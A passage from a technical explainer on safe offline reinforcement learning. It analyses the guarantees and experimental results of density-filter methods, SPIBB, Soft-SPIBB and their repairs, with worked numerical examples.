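for every policy π_c whose escape probability is at most ε_ζ. The theorem itself hides the factor of 47, which comes from the constants in the appendix. The failure probability is 3δ because three things can go wrong, each with probability δ: the density estimate, the regressions and the choice of a policy from Π.

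The first line is the sampling error. It grows in proportion to C, so halving b doubles it, and the user then needs four times as many rows to bring it back down. In Jiang and Xie's bounds, the density ratio appears under a square root instead. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because regression errors add up over the rounds of evaluation, a second because a wrong evaluation misdirects the next policy at every later step, and a third because the resulting losses add up over successive policies. Together, the three factors multiply the error by 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and by a million at γ = 0.99.

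C looks like a density ratio but can be much larger than the actual ratio. If the data and a policy both spread their visits evenly over 20 pairs, the density ratio is 1. With b = 0.05, the highest threshold these pairs can pass, and U = 1, the theorem has C = 20. The two values differ because the filter compares μ̂ with a fixed number rather than with the policy's visits. Liu and colleagues note that filtering on the density ratio itself would remove the need for U, but the algorithm would need a new filter for each policy it tries.

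U is never more than 1 in discrete spaces. It could be infinite in continuous spaces, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is finite if the initial states, the transitions and the policies all have bounded densities. The condition on transitions fails in a simulator where the current state and action determine the next state exactly.

In the second line, ε_μ is the error of the density estimate in total variation distance, which in a discrete space is half the sum of |μ̂(s,a) − μ(s,a)| over all pairs. With C = 20 and γ = 0.9, the theorem multiplies ε_μ by 120,000 V_max, so this term stays below V_max only if ε_μ is below about 0.000008. When the density is estimated from counts, ε_μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

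The other quantity in that line, ε_F, measures how far F is from Bellman completeness under the filtered operator. A class that is complete in the usual sense might not meet this condition. In the third line, ε_Π is the average loss in filtered value from using the best policy in Π instead of the best action in each state. Both are 0 if F contains every possible table of values and Π contains every deterministic policy. Otherwise, they may not shrink as the dataset grows.

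The term with γ^(K−1) comes from stopping the evaluation after K regressions. Running more regressions shrinks it, which requires only more computation. At γ = 0.9, K = 100 brings it below 0.01 V_max.

The last line is the loss that the filter causes for the comparison policy. If an optimal policy rarely visits pairs with a density of 2b or less, Corollary 1 bounds the distance from the best achievable return. The factor of 2 allows for error in the density estimate, because a pair with a true density above 2b fails the filter only if its estimate is too low by more than b.

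The bound for MBS-QI, Theorem 2, has one factor of 1/(1−γ) fewer but an additional term,

2C/(1−γ)² × ‖Q_c − T_ζ Q_c‖.

Here Q_c is the Q-function of π_c, and the norm is the root mean square over the data. The term is zero if Q_c solves the filtered optimality equation on the data. If π_c is not the best policy, more data will not necessarily make the term small. Liu and colleagues report that the term was often negligible in practice, but they call the guarantee for MBS-QI slightly weaker.

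### When the behaviour policy is badly covered by its own data

Theorem 1 compares the new policy with the best policy that the data cover well. The behaviour policy may not be well covered, even though it produced the data. Suppose a larger clinic makes 60% of its decisions in a few common situations and the other 40% in hundreds of rare ones, each with a density below b. If discounted visits have the same shares, its doctors' policy has an escape probability of 0.4. The last term of the theorem is then 0.4 × V_max/0.1 = 4V_max, but no policy can be worse than another by more than V_max. This term alone exceeds V_max whenever ε_ζ is above 1 − γ.

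Collecting more data at the same b does not reduce the term, because n does not appear in it. Lowering b lets more pairs pass, but it also increases C, which increases the terms for sampling and density errors.

Part of the problem is loose counting. The proof charges up to V_max for each visit to a filtered pair, although a cut-off trajectory can lose that much only once. If each month brings a rare pair with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others, then counting only the first such visit gives

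V_max × 0.4/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87 V_max.

That is a valid bound but still close to useless. The new policy could lose most of the doctors' performance without contradicting it.

In the original clinic, by contrast, crises make up 0.1% of the rows. Even at b = 0.01, where both drugs fail the test in a crisis, the last term is only 0.001 × 10/0.1 = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. So whether the doctors' policy counts as well covered depends on what share of its cases are rare. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper asked what happens if the well-covered policies are all poor. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only a policy about as good as the best of them.

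For finite spaces, Liu and colleagues obtain safe policy improvement by a condition on b. Let μ_min be the smallest density among the pairs that the behaviour policy ever visits. If b ≤ μ_min, the behaviour policy visits no pair with a density below b, and its escape probability is 0. Corollary 2 then says that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ(π_b) − Õ( V_max/(b(1−γ)³) × ( |S||A|/n + √(|S||A|/n) ) + γ^K V_max/(1−γ)² ),

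where Õ omits constants and logarithms.

Under this condition, the filter removes only pairs that the behaviour policy never visits, apart from errors in the density estimate. It therefore no longer protects the learner from rare actions. All the protection comes from having enough data to estimate even the rarest pair well. In the clinic, μ_min is 0.0001, or one expected row in 10,000, so the filter keeps the single crisis patient on drug A.

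The argument also has a gap, because the proof compares b with the true density while the algorithm compares it with the estimate. If b equals μ_min exactly, the estimate for the rarest pair falls below the threshold in about half of all datasets, and the escape probability is then no longer 0. Setting b to half of μ_min, as the margin from Corollary 1 suggests, could close the gap but would double C.

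### What the guarantee amounts to in numbers

In an easy case with 10 states, 2 actions and data spread evenly over the 20 state-action pairs, each pair has a density of 0.05, which is the highest b that Corollary 2 allows. With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of the square root is 1/(0.05 × 0.001) = 20,000. At a million samples, √(20/1,000,000) is about 0.0045, so the square-root term alone is about 89 V_max, ignoring constants and logarithms.

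| Samples | Possible loss according to the square-root term |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 89 V_max |
| 8 billion | V_max |
| 800 billion | 0.1 V_max |

With fewer than 8 billion samples, the bound exceeds V_max and so guarantees nothing. Limiting the loss to a tenth of V_max requires about 8 × 10¹¹ samples. Halving b for safety would quadruple both numbers. Including the constants and logarithms from the appendix loosens the bound further. With δ = 0.05 and V_max = 10, it is about 31,000 V_max at a million samples.

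The problem itself is fairly easy. A million samples give each pair 50,000 rows, enough to estimate any transition probability with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even the plain learner should do well with such data. The large numbers come from the generality of the proof, which Liu and colleagues designed for function classes rather than small tables. They acknowledge that its dependence on 1 − γ is worse than in results for tables.

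The clinic's figures fall far short of this standard. With 6 pairs, 10,000 rows and b = 0.0001, the formula allows a loss of about 250,000 V_max.

The bound shrinks with more data only if b√n grows, since its first term is proportional to 1/(b√n). With a fixed threshold on the number of rows, b√n shrinks instead. In the runs on the two small decision processes, Liu and colleagues set b = 10/n, so a pair needed ten rows however large the dataset was. C then grows in proportion to n, and the first term of Theorem 1 grows with √n. The algorithms did better with more data while their guarantee got weaker, so the theorem cannot explain their success.

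### Tests on control tasks

The larger experiments all use variants of Q-iteration, for which the theory is weaker. In CartPole, a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Liu and colleagues divided the continuous states into 10,000 bins and recorded 10,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 10% to 90% of the time. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

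With 20,000 pairs and only 10,000 rows, most pairs had no data. The published version tests MBS-QI with thresholds from 0.0005 to 0.005, or 5 to 50 rows. At the highest threshold, at most 200 pairs can pass the filter, since each must hold at least 1/200 of the data.

Liu and colleagues report that, at every level of randomness, MBS-QI performed better than or close to both the plain learner and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. This was not true of BCQL or SPIBB, but with many threshold settings MBS-QI only tied with SPIBB. Higher thresholds worked better when the behaviour policy acted less randomly. Random actions spread the data over more state-action pairs and lower the density of each, so a threshold that suits concentrated data removes too many pairs. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the highest threshold that still keeps a significant part of the state-action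 space.

For each method, the comparison used the threshold whose policies performed best in the simulator. Someone with only a dataset cannot choose b this way. The first version of the paper tried fewer thresholds for BCQL than for MBS-QI, which a reviewer thought might invalidate the conclusions. The published version tried more settings for the competing methods than for MBS-QI.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has continuous states and actions, so counts are useless. Liu and colleagues instead added a density filter to BCQ, which already avoids actions with a low estimated probability. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on the recorded states and used its training objective as a rough density score. The filter assigned a value of 0 to states that scored below the 2nd percentile of the dataset, which contained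 100,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy with added noise. Averaged over 5 seeds, plain BCQ's performance rose above that of behaviour cloning and then collapsed as training continued, while the filtered version's performance stayed steady.

A reviewer noticed that BCQ scored only about 1,000 in this test, compared with about 2,500 in a similar test in the original BCQ paper. The authors replied that BCQ's performance falls late in training, but this did not satisfy the reviewer. Another reviewer pointed out that Hopper's dynamics are deterministic, so the filter on states should have made little difference. The published version replaced the experiment with three tasks from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. The filtered method clearly beat BCQ on two of them and scored slightly lower on the third.

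In her 2022 lecture, Brunskill showed preliminary results for two existing methods with and without the filter. She also included conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method from 2020 that is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. A random policy scores 0 on this scale and an expert 100:

| Task | BCQ | BCQ with filter | BEAR | BEAR with filter | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 54.5 | 75.9 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 58.0 |
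| Half-cheetah | 40.7 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| Walker | 53.1 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 |

The filter improved BCQ on Hopper but made BEAR much worse there. It helped both methods on Walker and slightly hurt both on Half-cheetah. CQL had the best score on two of the three tasks. Brunskill expected newer methods that learn a model of the environment to also outperform MBS in practice, though MBS had stronger theoretical results. These methods date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about the current state of the art.

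### What later work kept

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) uses the same filter. Its tabular algorithm estimates μ(s,a) from counts, sets ζ to 1 where the estimate is at least b, and multiplies the values by ζ at each update.

Other theorists dropped the sharp cut-off. With n₀ = 10, it gives full credit to a pair with ten rows and none to a pair with nine, although the evidence is almost the same. A reviewer had asked whether a softer filter, with ζ proportional to the density, would also allow a proof. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related approach, which subtracts a penalty from each estimated Q-value, as Rashidinejad and colleagues do with bandits. A pair with nine rows then gets a slightly larger penalty than one with ten.

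Filters on the action probability are also still in use. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the estimated values of actions that are improbable under a learned model of the behaviour policy. One of its two methods for setting the threshold uses the lowest action probability that the model gives to any recorded state-action pair. No recorded action then falls below the threshold, however rare its state, so the single crisis patient on drug A in the clinic example would pass.

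## How do visit counts and a fallback to the old policy produce a guarantee?

A density filter leaves the choice of action arbitrary in states where every action has too little data. In those states, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) follows the old policy instead, so it needs the old policy's action probabilities as well as the dataset.

### One update, step by step

The learner first estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards from the dataset, as the plain learner does. It then marks every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ visits as untrusted. For an untrusted pair, the new policy copies the old probability π_b(a|s). In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the trusted action with the highest estimated Q-value.

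Suppose a state has 100 rows, the old policy takes its three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and N∧ is 20. Only the third action falls below the threshold.

| Action | Visits | Old probability | Estimated Q-value | Plain learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The update raises the state's estimated value from 5.7 to 6.3. This gain of 0.6 comes entirely from moving a probability of 0.6 from an action worth 5 to an action worth 6. The third action, whose estimate of 9 is doubtful, keeps the same probability, so the gain would be 0.6 even if that action were worthless.

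The learner then computes the updated policy's Q-values in the estimated process, updates the policy again, and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the policy that performs best in the estimated process among those that copy the old policy on untrusted pairs.

The clinic has only two drugs, so if one is untrusted in a state, the new policy must keep the doctors' probabilities for both. If drug A has to keep its probability of 0.1, for example, drug B must have 0.9. With N∧ = 100, the new policy is the same as the doctors' for every patient in crisis. It can differ for stable and unstable patients, because each state-drug pair for them has at least 598 rows.

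### Where the terms of the theorem come from

Write ρ̂(π) for the return of policy π in the estimated process. Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π̂ loses no more than ζ compared with the old policy, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) × √( (2/N∧) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ρ̂(π̂) − ρ̂(π_b)].

The last bracket is the learner's estimated improvement over the old policy. It is never negative, because the learner may choose the old policy itself. If the estimated improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

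The main difficulty in the proof is that the new policy still takes untrusted actions, whose consequences are poorly known. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat a trusted action, plus any untrusted actions that follow it, as one long action that ends when the policy is about to take a trusted action again. During the untrusted part, the new policy behaves exactly like the old one, which produced the data, so the recorded continuations show what will happen. Every long action begins with a trusted pair, which has at least N∧ visits.

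The term 1/√N∧ is the usual rate at which the error of an average over N∧ observations shrinks, so quadrupling the threshold halves the first term of ζ. The paper has no separate calculation for the step from single actions to long ones, only a remark that the proof resembles one by Petrik and colleagues.

The factor 2^|S| arises because the proof requires the whole estimated distribution over next states to be accurate. The total absolute difference between two distributions is twice the largest gap in the probability they assign to any set of states. There are 2^|S| sets of states, and the estimate must be close for all of them at once, for every state-action pair. The logarithm turns 2^|S| into |S| log 2, so the first term grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

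The factor 1/(1−γ) accounts for errors accumulating over time. If each distribution is wrong by at most ε, each decision can distort the value by up to 2εV_max, half from the reward and half from the next state. Over a discounted future, these errors sum to at most 2εV_max/(1−γ). The proof applies this bound to both the new policy and the old one, which gives the factor of 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough but have not proved it.

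The total number of rows does not appear in the formula. Adding data at the same N∧ does not change the first term, but more pairs pass the threshold, so the policy has more room to improve. In Petrik and colleagues' earlier bound, the least-visited pair in the whole dataset determines the error, and Laroche and colleagues note that this bound would have been trivial in all their experiments. In SPIBB the user sets N∧ instead, though the value the theorem requires is usually far too large to use. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), users typically fix N∧ and δ and then calculate ζ.

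Pairs can reach the threshold sooner if some of them are known to behave alike. On a slippery floor, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) adds up the visits to all pairs that share the same transition probabilities, even if those probabilities are unknown, and compares the total with N∧. Fewer pairs then fall back on the old policy, and the guarantee remains valid because the pooled rows are samples from the same distribution.

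The theorem also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) examines problems where the learner sees only part of the state. In these problems, a partly random policy can do better than a deterministic one because randomness makes up for some of the missing memory. SPIBB keeps the old policy's randomness while data are scarce but drops it once the counts are high enough. In a test on a dialogue problem called Voicemail, raising N∧ did not secure an improvement, but giving the new policy more memory did.

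### Copying the old policy compared with assigning a value of zero

The difference between SPIBB and the density filter shows in the regression targets. When MBS Q-iteration looks ahead to the next state s′, it uses the highest filtered value. SPIBB uses

r + γ [ Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) over untrusted a′ + p(s′) × max Q(s′,a′) over trusted a′ ],

where p(s′) is the total probability that the old policy gives to trusted actions.

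In the clinic, the density filter with a threshold of 100 rows gave both crisis drugs a value of 0. Under SPIBB, 90% of crisis patients instead get drug B, as they do under the doctors' policy, and the estimated value of the crisis state is 0.1 × 7.2 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.04. If drug A's true value is 2.16 and the estimate for B is right, the correct value is 4.54. The lucky patient on drug A still distorts the estimate, but drug A's value has a weight of only 0.1.

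Because of this, Theorem 2 also avoids the largest weakness of Liu and colleagues' bound, the term for the comparison policy's visits to filtered pairs. Where data are scarce, the new policy acts like the old one, so rare situations reduce the possible improvement without weakening the guarantee.

Because SPIBB follows the old policy where data are scarce, it can neither correct nor avoid that policy's rare mistakes. A learner that instead assigns low values where data are scarce tends to avoid those places, but it can be too cautious. Laroche and colleagues tested a robust method that maximizes the return in the worst plausible environment. On their 5 × 5 grid, it learned to stay in the middle, where data were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

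Scholl and colleagues sort methods for safe policy improvement into those that lower uncertain values and those that restrict the policy. For comparison with SPIBB, they built R-MIN, which gives every state-action pair with N∧ visits or fewer the worst possible value, R_min/(1−γ), where R_min is the lowest reward. In their tests, methods that lower values generally had better average results, but methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

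### Tests against other methods

On Laroche and colleagues' grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10%, and backwards 5%. Reaching the far corner gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The old policy has an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy has 0.6.

SPIBB's 1%-CVaR was at or above the old policy's return except when the threshold N∧ was low and the datasets had only ten trajectories. Raising N∧ made SPIBB more cautious, but with N∧ = 20 it still came close to the best policy on large datasets.

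The main competing method, reward adjustment, subtracts κ/√N(s,a) from each reward. With κ = 0.003, it had one of the two best averages, slightly ahead of SPIBB, but some of its policies were disastrous when data were scarce. It was also sensitive to the choice of κ. At 0.002 it behaved like the plain learner, and at 0.004 it was too cautious to approach the goal.

In the second experiment, the fallback helped most when the old policy was good. The experiment used randomly generated processes with 50 states and 4 actions, each leading to one of four possible next states, and old policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. With a poor old policy, the plain learner and the reward-adjusted method did best both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB stayed too close to the poor policy on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. With a nearly optimal old policy, only the SPIBB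 methods did well in the worst 1% of runs.

Theorem 2 cannot explain these results. With δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 10, the threshold Laroche and colleagues used on the random processes, the first term of ζ is about 236, while no return exceeds 1.

They also tested a variant that may lower the probability of an untrusted action but not raise it. In the three-action example, the third action keeps its probability of 0.1 because its estimated value is high, so the result is the same as before. If that estimate were 3 instead of 9, the variant would cut that probability to 0 and take the second action every time, while standard SPIBB would still keep it at 0.1.

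The guarantee does not cover this variant. Ten unlucky outcomes could make a good action look bad, and the learner would then drop it based on fewer samples than the threshold requires. Yet the variant was safer than standard SPIBB in most tests and usually had a higher average return, probably because old policies tend to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions they seldom take are often poor.

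When a uniformly random policy collected the data on the grid, an action's rarity no longer indicated its quality, and standard SPIBB did slightly better than the variant. Neither was completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and N∧ of 10 or less. The proof does not cover that experiment because the data did not come from the policy being copied.

### When the old policy has to be estimated

If the old policy is a doctor's, we can't look up its action probabilities as we could for a program, so we have to estimate them from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the probability of action a in state s as N(s,a)/N(s), where N(s,a) is the number of times a was taken in s and N(s) is the number of visits to s. If a state never occurs in the data, all actions there get the same probability.

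Their theorem covers any algorithm that has a guarantee when it knows the old policy. With an estimated policy, the tolerance becomes

ζ + 2R_max/(1−γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2m) ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward and m is the number of trajectories. The probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′.

The proof compares the new policy with the estimated old policy, and then the estimated old policy with the true one. The first comparison uses the original guarantee, on the grounds that the estimated policy could also have produced the data. For the second, Simão and colleagues bound how far the visits of the estimated and true policies can each differ from those in the dataset. The estimated policy depends on this dataset. They argue that the dependence only makes its visits and the dataset's more alike, but do not prove it formally.

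No choice of N∧ can reduce the extra term. Otherwise, as they point out, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a policy at least as good. The term shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, rather than the number of rows, because steps within a trajectory depend on one another. It also grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas ζ grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

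SPIBB relies most on its estimate of the old policy in rare states, where that estimate is least reliable. Suppose the clinic's doctors give drug A to one crisis patient in 50, but the record contains only ten crises, one of them treated with A. The estimated probability is then 0.1, so a policy that copies it gives drug A five times as often as the doctors do.

Simão and colleagues report that SPIBB lost little performance when it used an estimate of the old policy. They tested this on the random processes again, with 250,000 repetitions and a nearly optimal old policy. SPIBB's average return was even slightly higher with the estimated policy than with the true one. They suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour a good action, while the learner can avoid states where they favour a bad one. But with small datasets, the 1% quantile (the level that 99% of runs exceed) fell close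 to that of the estimated policy itself, which was well below the true policy's. The difference from ordinary SPIBB mostly disappeared at about 100 trajectories.

They also tested a simulated helicopter that must fly to a corner of its area. Because positions and speeds are continuous, they used pseudo-counts instead of visit counts. The pseudo-count for a state and an action is the sum of the state's similarities to the recorded states in which the old policy took that action. Laroche and colleagues had earlier combined pseudo-counts with a neural network on the same task. Given the true old policy, their version improved on it, while ordinary Q-learning with a neural network did much worse than the old policy.

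Simão and colleagues compared the true old policy, whose average return was 2.27, with two estimates of it. Each result covers 1,000 datasets:

| Policy that SPIBB copies | Average return, 3,000 rows | Runs better than the old policy | Average return, 10,000 rows | Runs better than the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True old policy | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| Neural-network estimate | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
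| Pseudo-count estimate | 2.23 | 51.4% | 2.75 | 93.0% |

SPIBB keeps much of its advantage with 10,000 rows, but with 3,000 rows the average improvement of 0.58 almost disappears, and just over half of the runs beat the old policy. The reward-adjusted method, which doesn't use the old policy, does far worse on the small datasets, averaging 0.37.

These figures help explain a later, less favourable finding. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that SPIBB's performance "significantly deteriorates when the behavior policy must be estimated". Liu and colleagues' rare-transition example had already suggested this problem. Simão and colleagues describe a small loss for their finite processes and for larger datasets, but their helicopter results show a large loss when data are scarce.

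### A budget in place of a threshold

SPIBB has the same sharp cut-off as the density filter. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change of policy that satisfies

Σ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε in every state,

where the sum runs over the actions. The error e(s,a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), so changes cost more where there are fewer data.

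For the earlier three actions with 60, 30 and 10 visits, setting e to 1/√N gives 0.13, 0.18 and 0.32. Moving the first action's entire probability of 0.6 to the second uses 0.6 × (0.13 + 0.18), or about 0.19, of the budget. With a budget of 0.19, the learner could instead move about 0.43 from the first action to the third, whereas SPIBB would never give the third action more than 0.1.

Finding the best policy within the budget is a linear program in each state. Nadjahi and colleagues also give a faster approximation, which moves probability from the lowest-value action to the one with the largest gain per unit of error. On random processes with a nearly optimal old policy, the approximation beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It also did better on the helicopter task and depended less on its setting. Simão and colleagues later found that estimating the old policy also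 reduced its performance less. With 10,000 rows, its average return fell from 3.54 to 3.30 or 3.45, depending on the estimate.

Nadjahi and colleagues called the method provably safe and offered two theorems. One applies only if the new policy looks at least as good as the old one in every state, judged by the old policy's estimated Q-values. Their algorithms ensure this only if they stop after a single update. The theorem for the full algorithm needs an assumption instead, namely that there is a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every pair (s,a),

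E[e(s′,a′)] ≤ κ e(s,a),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the old policy's action there. In other words, uncertainty may grow from one step to the next, but only by a factor below 1/γ.

The proof needs this because errors travel backwards. The error in a pair's value consists of its own error plus γ times the error at the next step, which contains γ times the error after that, and so on. If uncertainty grows by at most κ at each step, the total is proportional to

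e(s,a) × (1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …) = e(s,a)/(1 − κγ).

The sum is finite only if κγ is below 1.

### Why the assumption fails

Scholl and colleagues showed that, for any γ, there are simple processes in which no dataset satisfies the assumption. In one such process, a starting state has a single action that leads to each of n final states with probability 1/n. Suppose the data contain N visits to the starting state and N₁, …, N_n visits to the final states, with every final state visited at least once. Each visit to the starting state leads to one final state, so N₁ + … + N_n = N.

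The errors are proportional to 1/√N at the start and 1/√Nᵢ in final state i. The expected error one step later is therefore proportional to the average of 1/√Nᵢ. Two standard inequalities give a lower bound on it. The average of reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, and the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Hence

average of 1/√Nᵢ ≥ 1/(average of √Nᵢ) ≥ 1/√(N/n) = √n × 1/√N.

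So the uncertainty grows by a factor of at least √n in one step. The assumption requires this factor to be less than 1/γ, so it fails whenever √n > 1/γ. With two final states, it fails for every γ above 1/√2 (about 0.707), and most applications use a higher γ than that.

For example, if a state has four equally likely successors, 100 visits to it give each successor about 25. With e = 1/√N as before, the error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but γ = 0.9 allows it to grow by a factor of only 1.11. Collecting more data doesn't help, because all the counts grow in proportion. Other routes to the same successors can fix the problem by adding to their counts.

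The failure also occurs outside artificial examples. Scholl and colleagues checked the random processes that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of old policy and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every pair.

The counterexample refutes the proof, which leaves Soft-SPIBB without its guarantee. It does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies, since the process in the counterexample has only one action and every policy therefore has the same return. Simão and colleagues had extended the guarantee to estimated old policies, but their theorem presupposes an algorithm with a valid guarantee, so the extension fails too.

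### The repaired algorithm

Scholl and colleagues returned to the theorem that does not need the assumption, which also had a flaw. It applied Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent observations, to Q-values computed from an estimated model, which are not such averages. Estimating the old policy's Q-values directly from observed returns fixes this. For stable patients on drug B, the estimate Q̂(s,a) is the average of the returns recorded from each month in which a stable patient received the drug onward.

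Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds a second condition in every state:

Σ Q̂(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ Q̂(s,a) π_b(a|s).

By these estimates, the new policy's choice in each state must be at least as good as the old policy's. The error function is now

e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) log(2|S||A|/δ) ).

The factor 2^|S| has gone, because the proof no longer needs accurate probabilities for every set of next states.

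Let G_max be a bound on the size of any single return. Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy π satisfies

V^π(s) ≥ V^{π_b}(s) − ε G_max/(1−γ) in every state s.

The proof starts from the performance-difference identity, here with the old policy's true Q-values, Q_b. The difference between the two policies' values is the sum, over the new policy's discounted visits, of

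Σ Q_b(s,a) (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)).

We can split Q_b into the estimate Q̂ and its error. The added condition ensures that the part with Q̂ is never negative. The error is at most e(s,a) G_max for each state-action pair, so the budget limits the error part to ε G_max per visit. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the theorem.

The theorem needs no assumption about growing uncertainty because it requires estimates of only the old policy's values. The data contain whole returns under that policy, so errors can't build up through a chain of estimates. The theorem does require the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. Two visits to the same pair in one trajectory share many later rewards, so using both violates this condition. Using only one visit per trajectory would avoid the overlap but waste data.

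In 10,000 repetitions on each of two test problems, the repaired algorithm did slightly worse than the original approximation. One problem was the set of random processes. In the other, a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. Another heuristic without a proof did best of all the SPIBB methods on both problems, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, an idea it shares with the SPIBB variant that may lower the probability of rare actions but not raise it.

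For these comparisons, Scholl and colleagues tuned every method for performance. The tuned settings for the repaired algorithm included δ = 1, at which Theorem 3 guarantees nothing because it holds with a probability of at least 0.

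## How much data do the guarantees need before they say anything useful?

SPIBB's theorem gives the tolerated loss ζ for a chosen count threshold N∧. Solving it for N∧ instead gives the number of visits a state-action pair needs to justify a given tolerance. Scholl and colleagues did this for a small test problem with 25 states and 5 actions and got 1,832,114 visits per pair.

### A boat near a waterfall

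The problem is Wet Chicken, the boat and waterfall problem from the earlier comparison of SPIBB methods. The river has 5 × 5 positions, and the reward rises from 0 to 4 towards the waterfall. The paddler can drift, move left or right, or paddle back at half or full strength, and turbulence makes the outcome partly random. With γ = 0.95, the average return is 43.1 for the best policy, 20.7 for a uniformly random one, and 29.5 for the old policy in this test, which acts at random 20% of the time.

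Scholl and colleagues allowed a loss of 8 with δ = 0.05. That is generous, since 29.5 − 8 = 21.5 is hardly better than paddling at random. Leaving out the estimated improvement, which nobody knows before training, the threshold is

N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) × log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ).

They take V_max to be about 20, after shifting the values to centre on 0. Their printed formula omits the square on V_max and would give only about 103,000. With the square, the result is 80,000 × 25.85, or about 2.07 million. Their own figure corresponds to a V_max of about 18.8 with the square, so they evidently included it in the calculation.

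The dataset has to be far larger than N∧. SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there pass this threshold, because a single trusted action keeps its old probability. The old policy takes each of its less favoured actions 4% of the time, so a second action reaches the threshold of 2.07 million visits only after about 52 million visits to that state. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of the rest of the test because it would only have copied the old policy.

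### Proved bounds and actual results

They did test the repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, whose tolerance is εG_max/(1−γ). With a budget of ε = 0.01 and G_max = 40, the tolerance is again 8. The method does better than SPIBB here because it can make partial changes. At δ = 0.01, if two actions have 10,000 visits each, it can move about 11 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Moving all the probability would take about 810,000 visits to each action.

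A second version replaces Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of observations, with a bound by Maurer and Pontil that also uses their variance. For 10,000 values between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the new bound limits the error of the average to 0.0036 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding's inequality. With ten values, the new bound is worse, at 1.04 compared with Hoeffding's 0.39.

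The third method, DUIPI, estimates a variance for every Q-value. It passes the uncertainty in the estimated transition probabilities and rewards backwards from state to state, along with the values. Subtracting 2.33 standard deviations from a Q-value gives a lower bound that should hold with 99% probability.

Each result below is the average return of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs:

| Steps in the data | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | Same, with variance | Proved bound for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
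|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Even the worst policies beat the old one, but the proof for repaired Soft-SPIBB guarantees only that the loss is at most 8 after a million steps. The user can set a lower limit on the loss, but then the policy improves less. With a limit of 4, the worst 1% of policies average only 30.9 after a million steps, or 33.2 with the variance-based bound.

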